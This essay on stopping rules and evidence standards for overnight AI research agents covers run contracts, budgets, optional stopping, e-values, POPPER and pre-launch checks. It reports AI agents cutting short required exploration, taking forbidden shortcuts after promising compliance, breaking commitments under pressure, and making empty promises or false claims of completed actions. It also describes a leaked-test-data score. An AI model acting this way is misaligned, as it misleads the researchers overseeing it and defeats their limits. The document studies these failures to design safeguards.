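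*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a more dramatic overrun. Two agents in a team of four reportedly asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, a company that was promoting a product to prevent such failures. The weekly costs in that account are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, about $21,000 less than the reported bill. Given this gap and the company's commercial motive, the story is not good evidence of what a missing stopping rule costs.

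### The Agent Contracts definition

The definition that Ye and Tan propose does not depend on that story. They describe a bounded run as a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The table applies it to an invented example, the night run, in which an agent improves a training script between 22:00 and 06:00 on a budget of $500. The score is validation bits per byte, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, and starts at 1.000.

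| Part | What it sets | In the night run |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives, and checks that it is valid | The training script as saved at 22:00, the data, the evaluation code and the written instructions |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of what the agent delivers | The best trusted script, and a log entry for every experiment, including failures |
| S, skills | The tools and abilities the agent may use | Editing and running the training script, and saving or restoring versions of it. All other project files are read-only |
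| R, resources | A budget for each resource | $500 for model fees and machine rental together, with at most $75 in any hour; 96 experiments of up to five minutes' training |
| T, time | A start time and a maximum duration τ | 22:00 and eight hours |
| Φ, success criteria | Conditions with weights; the run succeeds if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to at least a threshold θ | One condition: a score of 0.950 or lower in three repeat trainings from different random starting points |
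| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the run whether or not it has succeeded | The rules in the next table |

The night run has only one success condition because weighting several conditions can hide a serious failure in one of them. If a good score counted for 0.8, reproducibility counted for 0.2 and the threshold was 0.8, a result with a good score would count as a success even if nobody could reproduce it.

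The hourly spending limit exists because of the GPT-5.6 Sol run. Once an hour's $75 is spent, the harness waits until the next hour, so the money cannot run out before 04:00.

Ye and Tan list four common termination conditions. A run ends if its consumption of any resource reaches the budget (cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for some resource i), if the elapsed time exceeds τ, if somebody cancels it, or if it hits an error from which it cannot recover. They also define four end states:

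- Fulfilled: the run met its success criteria within its limits.
- Violated: it broke a limit on resources or time before succeeding.
- Expired: it exceeded its maximum duration.
- Terminated: somebody cancelled it from outside.

Ye and Tan write that every contract reaches exactly one of these states, but their conditions overlap. The resource limit allows consumption to equal the budget (cᵢ ≤ bᵢ), yet a run counts as violated as soon as it does. A night run that completed the last of its 96 permitted experiments would therefore have both kept the limit and violated it. If that experiment also reached the target score, the run would be fulfilled as well. Running past the time limit fits both "violated" and "expired", while an unrecoverable error ends the contract but matches none of the four states. A working contract needs an order of precedence for cases where more than one state applies.

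There is some evidence that explicit limits save money. Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average token use by 90%. The pair solved 37 problems with them and 42 without. That difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Without the limits, the standard deviation of token use was about twice the average, so much of the saving probably came from a few runaway cases.

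### The night run's rules in order

After each experiment, the harness checks the rules in this list in order until one ends or pauses the run. It responds to a stop command and to the 06:00 deadline at any time.

| Order | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named person sends the stop command | End |
| 2 | A file that should be read-only has changed | End, and mark all results since the last clean check as invalid |
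| 3 | An experiment crashes or returns no score | Allow two repairs, then drop the idea and continue. Pause after five failed ideas in a row |
| 4 | A result beats the best score by more than 0.050, or three different scripts in a row give exactly the same score | Set the results aside for the morning, restore the last trusted script and continue. Pause the third time this happens |
| 5 | A trusted result meets the success condition | End |
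| 6 | The harness has launched 96 experiments, or less than $10 or six minutes remain | End |
| 7 | 30 experiments in a row have produced no new best score | The first time, open a fresh session, supply the log and ask for an untried kind of change. The second time, end |
| 8 | The agent asks for something outside its permissions, such as new data or a larger machine | Park the request and continue with permitted work |

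The order of the checks matters most when a result is too good. Suppose that at 03:10 an experiment scores 0.890, where lower is better and the previous best was 0.980, because an edit has leaked the test text into the training data. The result meets the target, and repeating the training would not expose the leak, which would be there every time. The harness checks plausibility first and sets the result aside, so the run cannot end as a false success. If the result turns out to be a real breakthrough, the agent has lost a few hours of building on it, but the script is still available in the morning.

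The limits also need precise definitions. Every launch counts towards the 96, including repairs and the repeat trainings that confirm a success. Ninety-six full five-minute trainings would take exactly eight hours, so with any time between experiments, the run will normally reach the time limit first. If the agent needs a minute between experiments, it will complete 80. The limit of 96 matters mainly when experiments end early, for example because they crash.

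The $10 reserve is needed because nobody knows what a model call costs until it finishes. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. For all 96 experiments in the night run to fit the budget, they can cost at most $5.21 each on average, so $10 leaves room for one that costs nearly twice as much.

The length of the plateau rule comes from a rough calculation. In one of Karpathy's example runs, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%. If every experiment had an independent 18% chance of a new best score, a night of 96 would include a streak of 20 failures about 25% of the time, even though the search was going well. For a streak of 30, the chance is about 3%. Gains usually become rarer as a script improves, so the real rate of false alarms would be higher.

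That is one reason why the first plateau does not end the run. The other is that agents in *Pando* and at Prolific got past a plateau after somebody asked for a different approach. Here the harness sends that request, so nobody has to be awake to make it.

A pause needs a limit too. When the night run pauses, the harness saves the state of the work and releases the rented machine. If nobody has replied by 06:00, the run ends. The log records every condition that was true and which rule ended the run, so a night that finds nothing can be recorded that way. The agent cannot end the run by declaring itself finished. If it tries, the harness prompts it for the next experiment, which has the same effect as Karpathy's instruction to continue, but with a fixed limit.

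### Who may change the contract

The researcher who launches the night run owns its contract and may change any term before 22:00. After that, the researcher or a named colleague may stop the run or tighten a limit, and the change takes effect immediately. Neither may loosen a limit during the run. More money, more time, a second editable file or a looser definition of success requires a new contract and a new run, partly because changing the terms after seeing results changes what can be concluded from them.

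The agent may propose a change to the contract by adding it, with reasons, to the parked requests. No agent, subagent or reviewing model may approve a change. Each version of the contract includes the time of the change, the name of the person who made it, the old and new wording, and the reason.

The shadow evaluations included a change that these terms would not allow. After the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated as weak rejects, Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours to find out how well they could do. They disclosed the extension and the reason for it. In the night run, the extra time would count as a second run, and the report of the first would still include the agent's results at the original deadline.

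## Why the rule is fixed before the results arrive

Extending a run costs money and can also change what the result means. If an agent collects data until the result looks good and then stops, an ordinary statistical test will produce too many false positives. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far.

### Testing after every batch

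Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training script is better than the old one. It runs each script several times from different random starting points and compares the average scores. A significance test turns the difference into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the scripts were equally good. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result. If the agent fixes the number of runs in advance and tests once, two equally good scripts will give a false positive 5% of the time.

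Now suppose the agent splits the same data into five equal batches, tests after each one and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. It has five chances of a false positive instead of one. Each test includes all the earlier data, so the risk is less than five times as high, but it still rises from 5% to about 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for longer series of tests.

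| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited testing, a false positive is certain. The measured difference between two equal scripts drifts up and down by chance and eventually crosses the threshold. The agent stops at that moment, so it never collects the later data that could bring the difference back.

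Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published a mathematical treatment of the problem of repeated testing in 1969. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note by McPherson with making the problem clear to doctors. In the cancer trials that Pocock surveyed, organisers typically looked at their data every four to six months. An agent can check its results after every training run, and its final report may give one p-value without mentioning the thirty tests before it. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because running one more batch is a sensible response to an unclear result.

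A stricter threshold solves the problem if the researcher fixes the number of tests first. According to Pocock, a threshold of 0.0158 for five tests, or 0.0106 for ten, keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. He works through a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as if its organisers had planned five analyses. At the fifth analysis, tumours had responded in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other, with a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05. Pocock calls this result interesting but inconclusive, though it would have been positive if the organisers had planned only one test.

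*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that such practices inflate error rates under one approach to statistical inference but not under another. This distinction matters little for an overnight loop. A researcher who uses the same loop every night needs to know how often the whole procedure approves useless changes, which is what Pocock's figures measure.

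### The best of a hundred attempts

A run that ends on schedule can still mislead if the agent tries many changes and reports the best one. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes to a script whose true score is already known, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The largest of 100 such draws is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change will appear to improve the score by about 0.0025.

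Ending the run earlier barely helps. The best of 10 useless changes appears to gain about 0.0015, and the best of 1,000 about 0.0032. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found similar growth in real data by training the same classifier from different random starting points and reporting only the best result. On average, this inflated the classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, by 0.016 for the best of 10 and 0.026 for the best of 100. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, the ratio a normal distribution predicts. The effect shrank as the test set grew and had almost vanished by 5,000 examples.

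A loop like autoresearch, which keeps any change that beats the best score so far, would make the 100 useless changes look like real progress. The tenth measurement has a one in ten chance of being the best yet, the twentieth one in twenty, and so on. Leaving out early results below the starting score, these chances add up to an average of 4.5 kept changes, each apparently better than the last. In Karpathy's example run the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, far more than the four or so that luck alone would produce. Some of that progress was almost certainly real, but we can't tell from the log which of the 15 changes were responsible.

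*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems. The model wrote four new versions at a time, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first rewrite, most proposals made performance worse. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the loop's own questions than on the unused ones when the loop had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

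**What repeated runs and fresh data correct**

Retraining the winning script produces measurements that weren't used to choose it. For the useless winner above, three new trainings would show an average gain of zero, give or take 0.0006. The researcher has to leave out the original lucky score, because averaging it in as a fourth measurement would restore an apparent gain of 0.0006. Selection bias also returns if the agent retrains its ten best scripts three times each and picks the best again. If all ten are useless, the new winner will appear to gain about 0.0009.

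Repeating a run averages out luck in the training, such as the peak that Prolific's agent could not reproduce, but it doesn't correct for luck in the choice of test text. A script that happens to suit one set of test text will suit it on every repeat, so this kind of luck can only be detected by testing on new text.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. It did not improve the search. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored highest. Drawing new questions in every round did not help either, in the one setting where they tried it.

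Test data are no longer fresh once the agent has seen scores on them, because its next ideas depend on those scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reuse one test set safely. The system, REUSE, hides the scores and shows the agent only which change, if any, REUSE has accepted. The agent can still learn from these decisions, so REUSE divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

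With an overall limit of 5% and eight candidates per round, each candidate in the first round gets an allowance of 0.16%. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the allowance has fallen to less than one in 10²⁰. The improvement needed to pass depends on the square root of a logarithm, so it is only about 2.6 times as large as in round one. In 200-round runs on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with 0% for REUSE. The final systems REUSE produced were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

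Autoresearch shows the agent an exact score after every experiment, so the REUSE guarantee would not apply to it. A researcher could leave that score in place for the search and keep a second test set on a machine that the agent cannot read and that returns only "accept" or "reject".

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

Pocock's thresholds require the researcher to plan every look at the data, whereas an e-value allows unplanned looks. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as money won by betting against that hypothesis.

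Suppose the hypothesis is that a new training method is no better than the old one. In each trial, the researcher trains a model with each method, from new random starting points and for the same length of time, then compares the models on text that wasn't used to choose the new method. If the hypothesis is true, the new method wins at most half of the trials on average.

The researcher starts with $1 and bets 40% of the money on the new method each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the methods are equally good, the average multiplier is

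0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1

so the researcher should expect no profit. A large profit is evidence that the methods are not equally good. The researcher rejects the hypothesis on reaching $20. Nine straight wins are enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. So are twelve wins and two losses, which give $20.41.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% risk because of Ville's inequality, which Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. If M is the running total and the hypothesis is true, then

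P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose someone starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. If their chance of ever reaching $20 were 10%, planning to quit at $20 would leave them with at least 0.1 × $20 = $2 on average. But no plan for quitting can make a profit on average from fair bets, so the average cannot exceed $1 and the chance cannot exceed 1/20, or 5%.

The word "ever" means that the 5% covers the whole sequence of trials, however long it is, so the researcher can check the total after every trial and stop at any time, for any reason. If the budget runs out at $7, the researcher can report $7 and carry on from there another night. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), checking the data 100 times with an ordinary 5% test gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-value procedure.

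Because of this freedom, the betting test needs nine straight wins to reach significance, whereas a single planned test of five trials needs only five (p = 0.03). The size of the bet also matters. Betting 40% works best for a method that wins 70% of its trials, and the total then takes roughly 36 trials to reach $20. A method that wins 60% is also a real improvement, but 40% bets would typically shrink its total, while 20% bets would bring it to $20 in about 150 trials. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) makes the general point that a test of this kind can be valid and still have no power to detect anything.

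**Testing many hypotheses**

The $20 threshold limits the risk of a false positive for one hypothesis. If an agent gave each of 100 useless methods its own betting test, up to five would pass on average. E-values therefore solve the problem of optional stopping but not that of selection among many attempts.

A procedure called e-BH corrects for the number of hypotheses by limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. With 100 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten findings together need only 100 each. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied e-BH to AI systems that search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns the systems reported were false. Setting aside half of the budget for new tests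 and applying e-BH to the results lowered the rate to about the 10% target, but the systems also made 36% fewer true discoveries.

Stopping needs more care when several tests run side by side. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the guarantee can fail if a researcher stops one test because of results from another and their data are related.

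### POPPER: a sequence of tests run by agents

The head-to-head trials above repeat the same comparison. Research agents more often have a broad claim and several different ways to check it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system for this and named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. It works in a loop:

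1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a test for it, then criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. A second model rates how closely the test bears on the hypothesis. If the rating is too low, the design agent has to propose another test.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running total.
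5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false positive, POPPER accepts the claim. Otherwise it starts again, up to a maximum number of tests.

The conversion is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, which matches the paper's worked example, this simplifies to e = 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

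The worked example tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. With α = 0.1, the total has to reach 10.

| Test | p-value | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
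| Do genetic variants that change ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues give no total for the third test, which failed to run, but their final figure is correct only if the failure halved the money. This penalty is sensible because without it, an agent could make an unwelcome analysis crash and lose nothing.

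**What the guarantee depends on**

The 10% limit on false positives rests on three assumptions. If the main claim is false, every consequence that POPPER tests must be false too. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so the design agent sees the names of tables and columns but not the data in them. And the decision to stop may depend only on data already collected.

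Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of real data, which destroys any relationship between them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allowed three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench, which draws on six fields, and five tests per hypothesis on the two sets of gene hypotheses. In the table below, power is the share of true hypotheses that POPPER accepted.

| Hypotheses | False positives | Power | False positives without the relevance check | False positives with Fisher's method |
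|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, does not account for stopping early. It found more of the true hypotheses but produced far too many false positives. POPPER stayed close to the 10% limit on all three sets. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, it performed about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians and worked almost ten times as fast, though nine people are too few to reveal a modest difference.

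The fourth column shows how much depends on the first assumption. Without the relevance check, agents ran tests whose outcomes had little to do with the hypothesis, and the false positive rate on gene hypotheses rose to 30% or more. Weaker models broke the assumptions even with the check in place. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Much stronger models are now available, but no model guarantees that the assumptions hold. Among the POPPER failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause, at 36%, was an agent misinterpreting a p-value. The statistics can protect against stopping when the results happen to look good, but they can't correct for an agent running the wrong test.

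### What to fix, and when

With an ordinary test, the researcher has to fix everything before the first result, including how many times to look at the data. E-values relax only some of these requirements. Brannath and Fischer explain that the researcher can leave the stopping time open, but must settle the design and test for each stage before that stage's data arrive.

| Decision | Ordinary test | E-values |
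|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis and how to measure it | Before any data | Before the data that test it |
| How many times to look | Before the first look | Never needs fixing |
| When to stop | Before the first look | Any time |
| The size of each bet | Does not apply | Before the trial it applies to |
| Limits on money, time and permissions | Before launch | Before launch |

The rule about bets is easy to break by accident. Suppose an agent runs 18 trials of a useless method and wins nine, as one would expect. If it decides after each trial whether that trial counts, and finds a reason to exclude each of the nine losses, its total is $20.66 and it rejects the hypothesis. Logging the bet before each trial prevents this.

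A target also needs to be fixed in advance, along with the number of attempts allowed to meet it. The night run succeeds if a script scores 0.950 or lower in each of three repeat trainings. With noise of 0.001, a script whose true score is 0.9505, just short of the target, has a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the agent could repeat the whole check up to ten times, that chance would rise to 26%.

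Budgets and safety limits need to be set in advance for a different reason: a limit that the agent or the researcher can relax when it becomes inconvenient provides no protection in the situation it was meant for. Spending another $100 does not bias an e-value, but a researcher who wakes at 05:30 to a score of 0.952 will be tempted to pay for two more hours, or to decide that 0.952 was good enough all along. Agents can also relax requirements, as those in the shadow evaluations did when they cut short their required exploration.

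A safety limit should not depend on the evidence. The agent has no reason to edit the evaluation code or reach machines outside its sandbox, however promising a change looks.

### The case against fixed plans

A fixed plan can keep researchers from following up a result that nobody thought to test, which is sometimes the most valuable kind. It can also commit them to an analysis that later turns out to be a poor choice. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* notes that optional stopping, or testing repeatedly while adding data, can raise the false positive rate to 14.3% but also makes a study more likely to detect a real effect. The overall effect of optional stopping on whether findings hold up therefore has to be calculated.

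The most detailed reply comes from Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro's proposal covers experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, for example to see how they negotiate or make moral choices. It does not cover research that agents carry out themselves, but the main argument still applies, because an agent has as many choices to make and can rerun its own experiments as easily.

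Vaccaro showed how much those choices matter in a simulation that ran 2,430 versions of one experiment. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt wording, the treatment of outliers and other details that researchers could reasonably set differently. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported only one version could have supported any conclusion about anchoring, and one who picked three models that agreed could have presented the finding as robust.

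In Vaccaro's template, researchers list the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rules for excluding responses, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The plan can include branches if they are specified in advance. For example, researchers can state that if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, they will add 500 tokens of context to the prompts.

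**Cheap experiments**

John Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Publishing the code lets other people reproduce the final version but doesn't show them the earlier ones. The arithmetic of selection supports Vaccaro. When a researcher tests 100 useless changes, at least one will reliably appear to help by chance, and only the full log shows that 100 were tested.

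**Surprises**

Vaccaro addresses the worry about discovery by separating exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. Researchers may explore freely and report whatever they find, as long as they label the findings as exploratory and test them on new data.

Hu and Tang's study shows why the second step is useful. In their exploratory runs, loops that found no real improvements gradually got worse, as an earlier paper had reported, but this decline did not recur in their preregistered runs. They also reported that several of their registered predictions failed, including that stricter acceptance rules would give better results. Patra and Jha cite a broader comparison from psychology, in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of standard articles but in only 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Part of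 that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

An overnight run can be divided the same way. The agent searches freely for six hours, then spends the last two comparing its best script with the original in twelve ten-minute trials. If the noise in each score is 0.001, a script with a true gain of 0.002 would reach $20 about 75% of the time. A script with a true gain of 0.001 would reach it only about 20% of the time, so small gains need more than one night.

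**Amendments**

Keeping to a plan that turns out to be wrong can waste the rest of a run, for example when a researcher finds a bug in the evaluation code partway through. Vaccaro accepts changes that the researcher discloses and justifies. An amendment made during a run is more useful if the researcher also states which results they had already seen. The amended plan then applies only to data collected afterwards, because the results that prompted a change cannot also confirm it.

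A dishonest researcher could still explore for weeks, write a plan that predicts the findings and register it as if it had been written before the work began. Vaccaro concedes that no template can prevent lying, but argues that a registered plan leaves a record that makes lying riskier. An agent's run can leave a stronger record, because software can log every experiment and a trusted timestamp can show which version of the plan existed at launch.

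## Confirming the rule before the run starts

Even a plan with a trusted timestamp can fail overnight if the agent misreads it, if the software implements a slightly different rule, or if a stop ends the agent but leaves its jobs running. It is much better to find these faults in the afternoon, while somebody is awake to fix them. Four checks catch most of these faults, though passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

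| Check | A pass shows | A pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the rule to invented cases | This model can interpret the instructions correctly | That it will follow them at 4 a.m. |
| Somebody compares the written rule with the code and settings | The two agree on every case tried | That a stop has any effect outside the program |
| Somebody triggers each stop on purpose | Jobs and charges ended that time | That they will end after eight hours of real work |
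| An outsider holds a dated fingerprint of the agreed files | Nobody has changed those files since | That the rule is sensible, or that the run used those files |

### Asking the agent to apply the rule

Pilots and surgical teams use read-back, in which the listener repeats an instruction so that the speaker can catch mistakes. It mainly guards against mishearing. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* cites an analysis of surgical claims in which spoken breakdowns accounted for about 85% of communication-related harm and written ones for 4%. An agent receives its instructions in writing, so they are more likely to be incomplete than misheard.

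Repeating a rule back isn't enough to fill gaps in its wording. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that trauma teams confirmed 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 orders for blood. The study followed an incident in which an incomplete order led to a woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive. Repeating such an order word for word would leave it just as incomplete. The agent should therefore also apply the rule to cases near its limits, where gaps in the wording show up.

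The night run's contract has such a gap. Suppose the agent has spent $74 since 23:00 and the next experiment will probably cost $5. The contract allows at most $75 in any hour, so the experiment should wait. But the harness waits only once the $75 is spent, so the experiment could start. "Any hour" could also mean either a clock hour or any 60 minutes. With clock hours, the agent could spend $75 just before 23:00 and another $75 just after. The researcher chooses clock hours and rules out any launch that would probably exceed the limit.

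When an answer is wrong, the researcher should correct the written instructions and ask a fresh session, because a correction made in conversation exists only in that conversation. It also helps to ask about each case several times, since a model's answers vary. If the agent misapplies a rule 10% of the time, asking once has only a 10% chance of revealing the error, while asking 20 times has an 88% chance.

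**Why a correct answer is weak evidence about conduct**

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents computer tasks with unusual rules and tested their understanding with a multiple-choice question before they acted. It posed the question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer could not influence the run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. Some tasks were hard for other reasons, so the 40-point gap overstates how often the agent broke a rule it understood.

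An agent's promise to comply is even less informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model committed strongly in every run, then broke that commitment under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told older models to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten runs and took a shortcut in every one. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to 75%.

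Models also become worse at following rules as a conversation grows, and two kinds of rule that the night run depends on, numerical limits and prohibitions, seem especially vulnerable. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had to avoid recommending anything over $50, but eight turns later recommended headphones that cost $349. Such limits accounted for 63% of the failures on logical rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across 4,416 trials, models became less likely to follow prohibitions in long contexts but kept following instructions to do something.

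Agents follow vague instructions even less reliably. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that followed only rules that somebody could check from its output, such as a two-sentence cap on replies, and it broke some of those. It followed none of the rules about its manner, such as not being too agreeable. An instruction to "be careful with money" would probably fail too, even if the agent explained it well.

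**Promises the agent has no means of keeping**

An agent that says it will stop at 06:00 may have no clock, or may be waiting for a training job at that time. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. They sent 293 requests, such as to set a reminder, to models with no tools. Of the responses from four small open-weight models, 45.9% contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done something. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though that model also judged the responses, including its own.

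A short statement of what the agent could and could not do cut the small models' failures to 25%. When the models had a scheduling tool, the same kind of statement made no difference. The night run's instructions should therefore state that the harness ends the run, and one of the test questions should be "What will stop the run at 06:00?", to catch an agent that believes it will stop the run itself.

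### Comparing the written rule with the code

The harness follows its code, whatever the contract contains. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) discloses a mismatch between the two in a pilot experiment, which tested whether restoring an agent's original description of itself also restores its behaviour. The experiment used two model families and two measures of change, which gave four results.

Two days before the run, Tallam wrote down the condition for going on to a larger study. The lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 0.30 on at least one measure, in both model families. The program that delivered the verdict required only one of the four results to pass. All four did, so the decision was the same under either rule, and Tallam corrected the code 42 seconds after recording the verdict. If only one family had passed, the program would have approved a study that the written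 rule would have blocked. Its output would have looked normal because the approval message depended on the same faulty condition.

Checking every combination of results before the run would easily have exposed the error in the code and forced a choice between two readings of the written rule. Four results that can each pass or fail give 16 combinations, and the faulty code approves 15 of them. The written rule approves nine if each family may pass on either measure, or seven if both must pass on the same one.

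A similar mistake is easy to make with the night run's plateau rule, which starts a fresh session after 30 experiments with no new best score and ends the run the second time this happens. Suppose the code checks whether at least 30 experiments have passed since the last best score. After one more experiment without a new best, the count is 31, the check passes again, and the run ends with the fresh session having had one attempt instead of 30. To match the written rule, the code has to reset the count when it opens the new session.

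Results exactly on a boundary need a test too. The contract sets aside any result that beats the best score by more than 0.050. An improvement from 0.990 to 0.940 is exactly 0.050, so the harness should accept it. But computers store most decimals approximately, and in ordinary Python 0.99 − 0.94 comes out slightly above 0.05, so the code would set the result aside. Rounding the difference before comparing it fixes the problem.

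**Missing information**

A fault in a program can also produce a believable number. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a simulation that tried to read a field that did not exist. A general error handler caught each crash and counted it as a failed trial, so the program reported a success rate of zero for a method that had never run. In another case, two parts of the software stored the same information in different forms, so a rule that worked in the enforcement code evaluated to false in the code that measured compliance. An automated test now compares the paper's formulas with the code and fails if they stop matching.

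In the night run, the amount spent is the dangerous number to lose. If the harness cannot reach the billing service and treats the missing figure as zero, it will never detect that the budget has run out. The contract has no rule for this, so before 22:00 the researcher adds one that pauses the run if the spending figure is missing.

**Settings outside the rule**

Correct code can still run with the wrong settings. Rented machines are often set to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the harness interprets a stop time of "06:00" as UTC, a run launched at 22:00 in New York in winter will end after three hours, while one launched at 22:00 in Tokyo will last 17 hours.

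Vaccaro also recommends recording timeouts, retry limits and the maximum number of tokens. Retries can undermine a cap on experiments. If the software that contacts the cloud provider silently retries each failed launch up to three times, 96 permitted launches can become 384 real ones.

The comparison is more reliable if the person who writes the expected answers did not write the code. Someone who misread the contract while programming will probably misread it again while testing.

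### Rehearsing every stop

A comparison on paper covers only the harness. Someone has to trigger a stop to find out whether it also shuts down the rented machines and ends the cloud provider's charges.

Suppose the researcher sends the stop command at 03:00 on a Saturday, two minutes into a training job. The harness closes the agent's program and records that the run has ended. But the job is running on a separate, rented machine, and the timer that should have ended it after five minutes was part of the agent's program, so nothing ends the job or returns the machine. If the machine costs $8 an hour and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, the team pays for 54 hours, or $432, which nearly doubles the cost of a $500 run.

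The first two checks could easily miss this, since the agent understands the rule and the code contains a line that ends the run on command, as the contract requires. Even a rehearsal of the 06:00 deadline might miss it, because the harness launches no jobs in the last six minutes and the final job has normally finished by then. Each stop therefore needs its own rehearsal, with a job in progress wherever possible.

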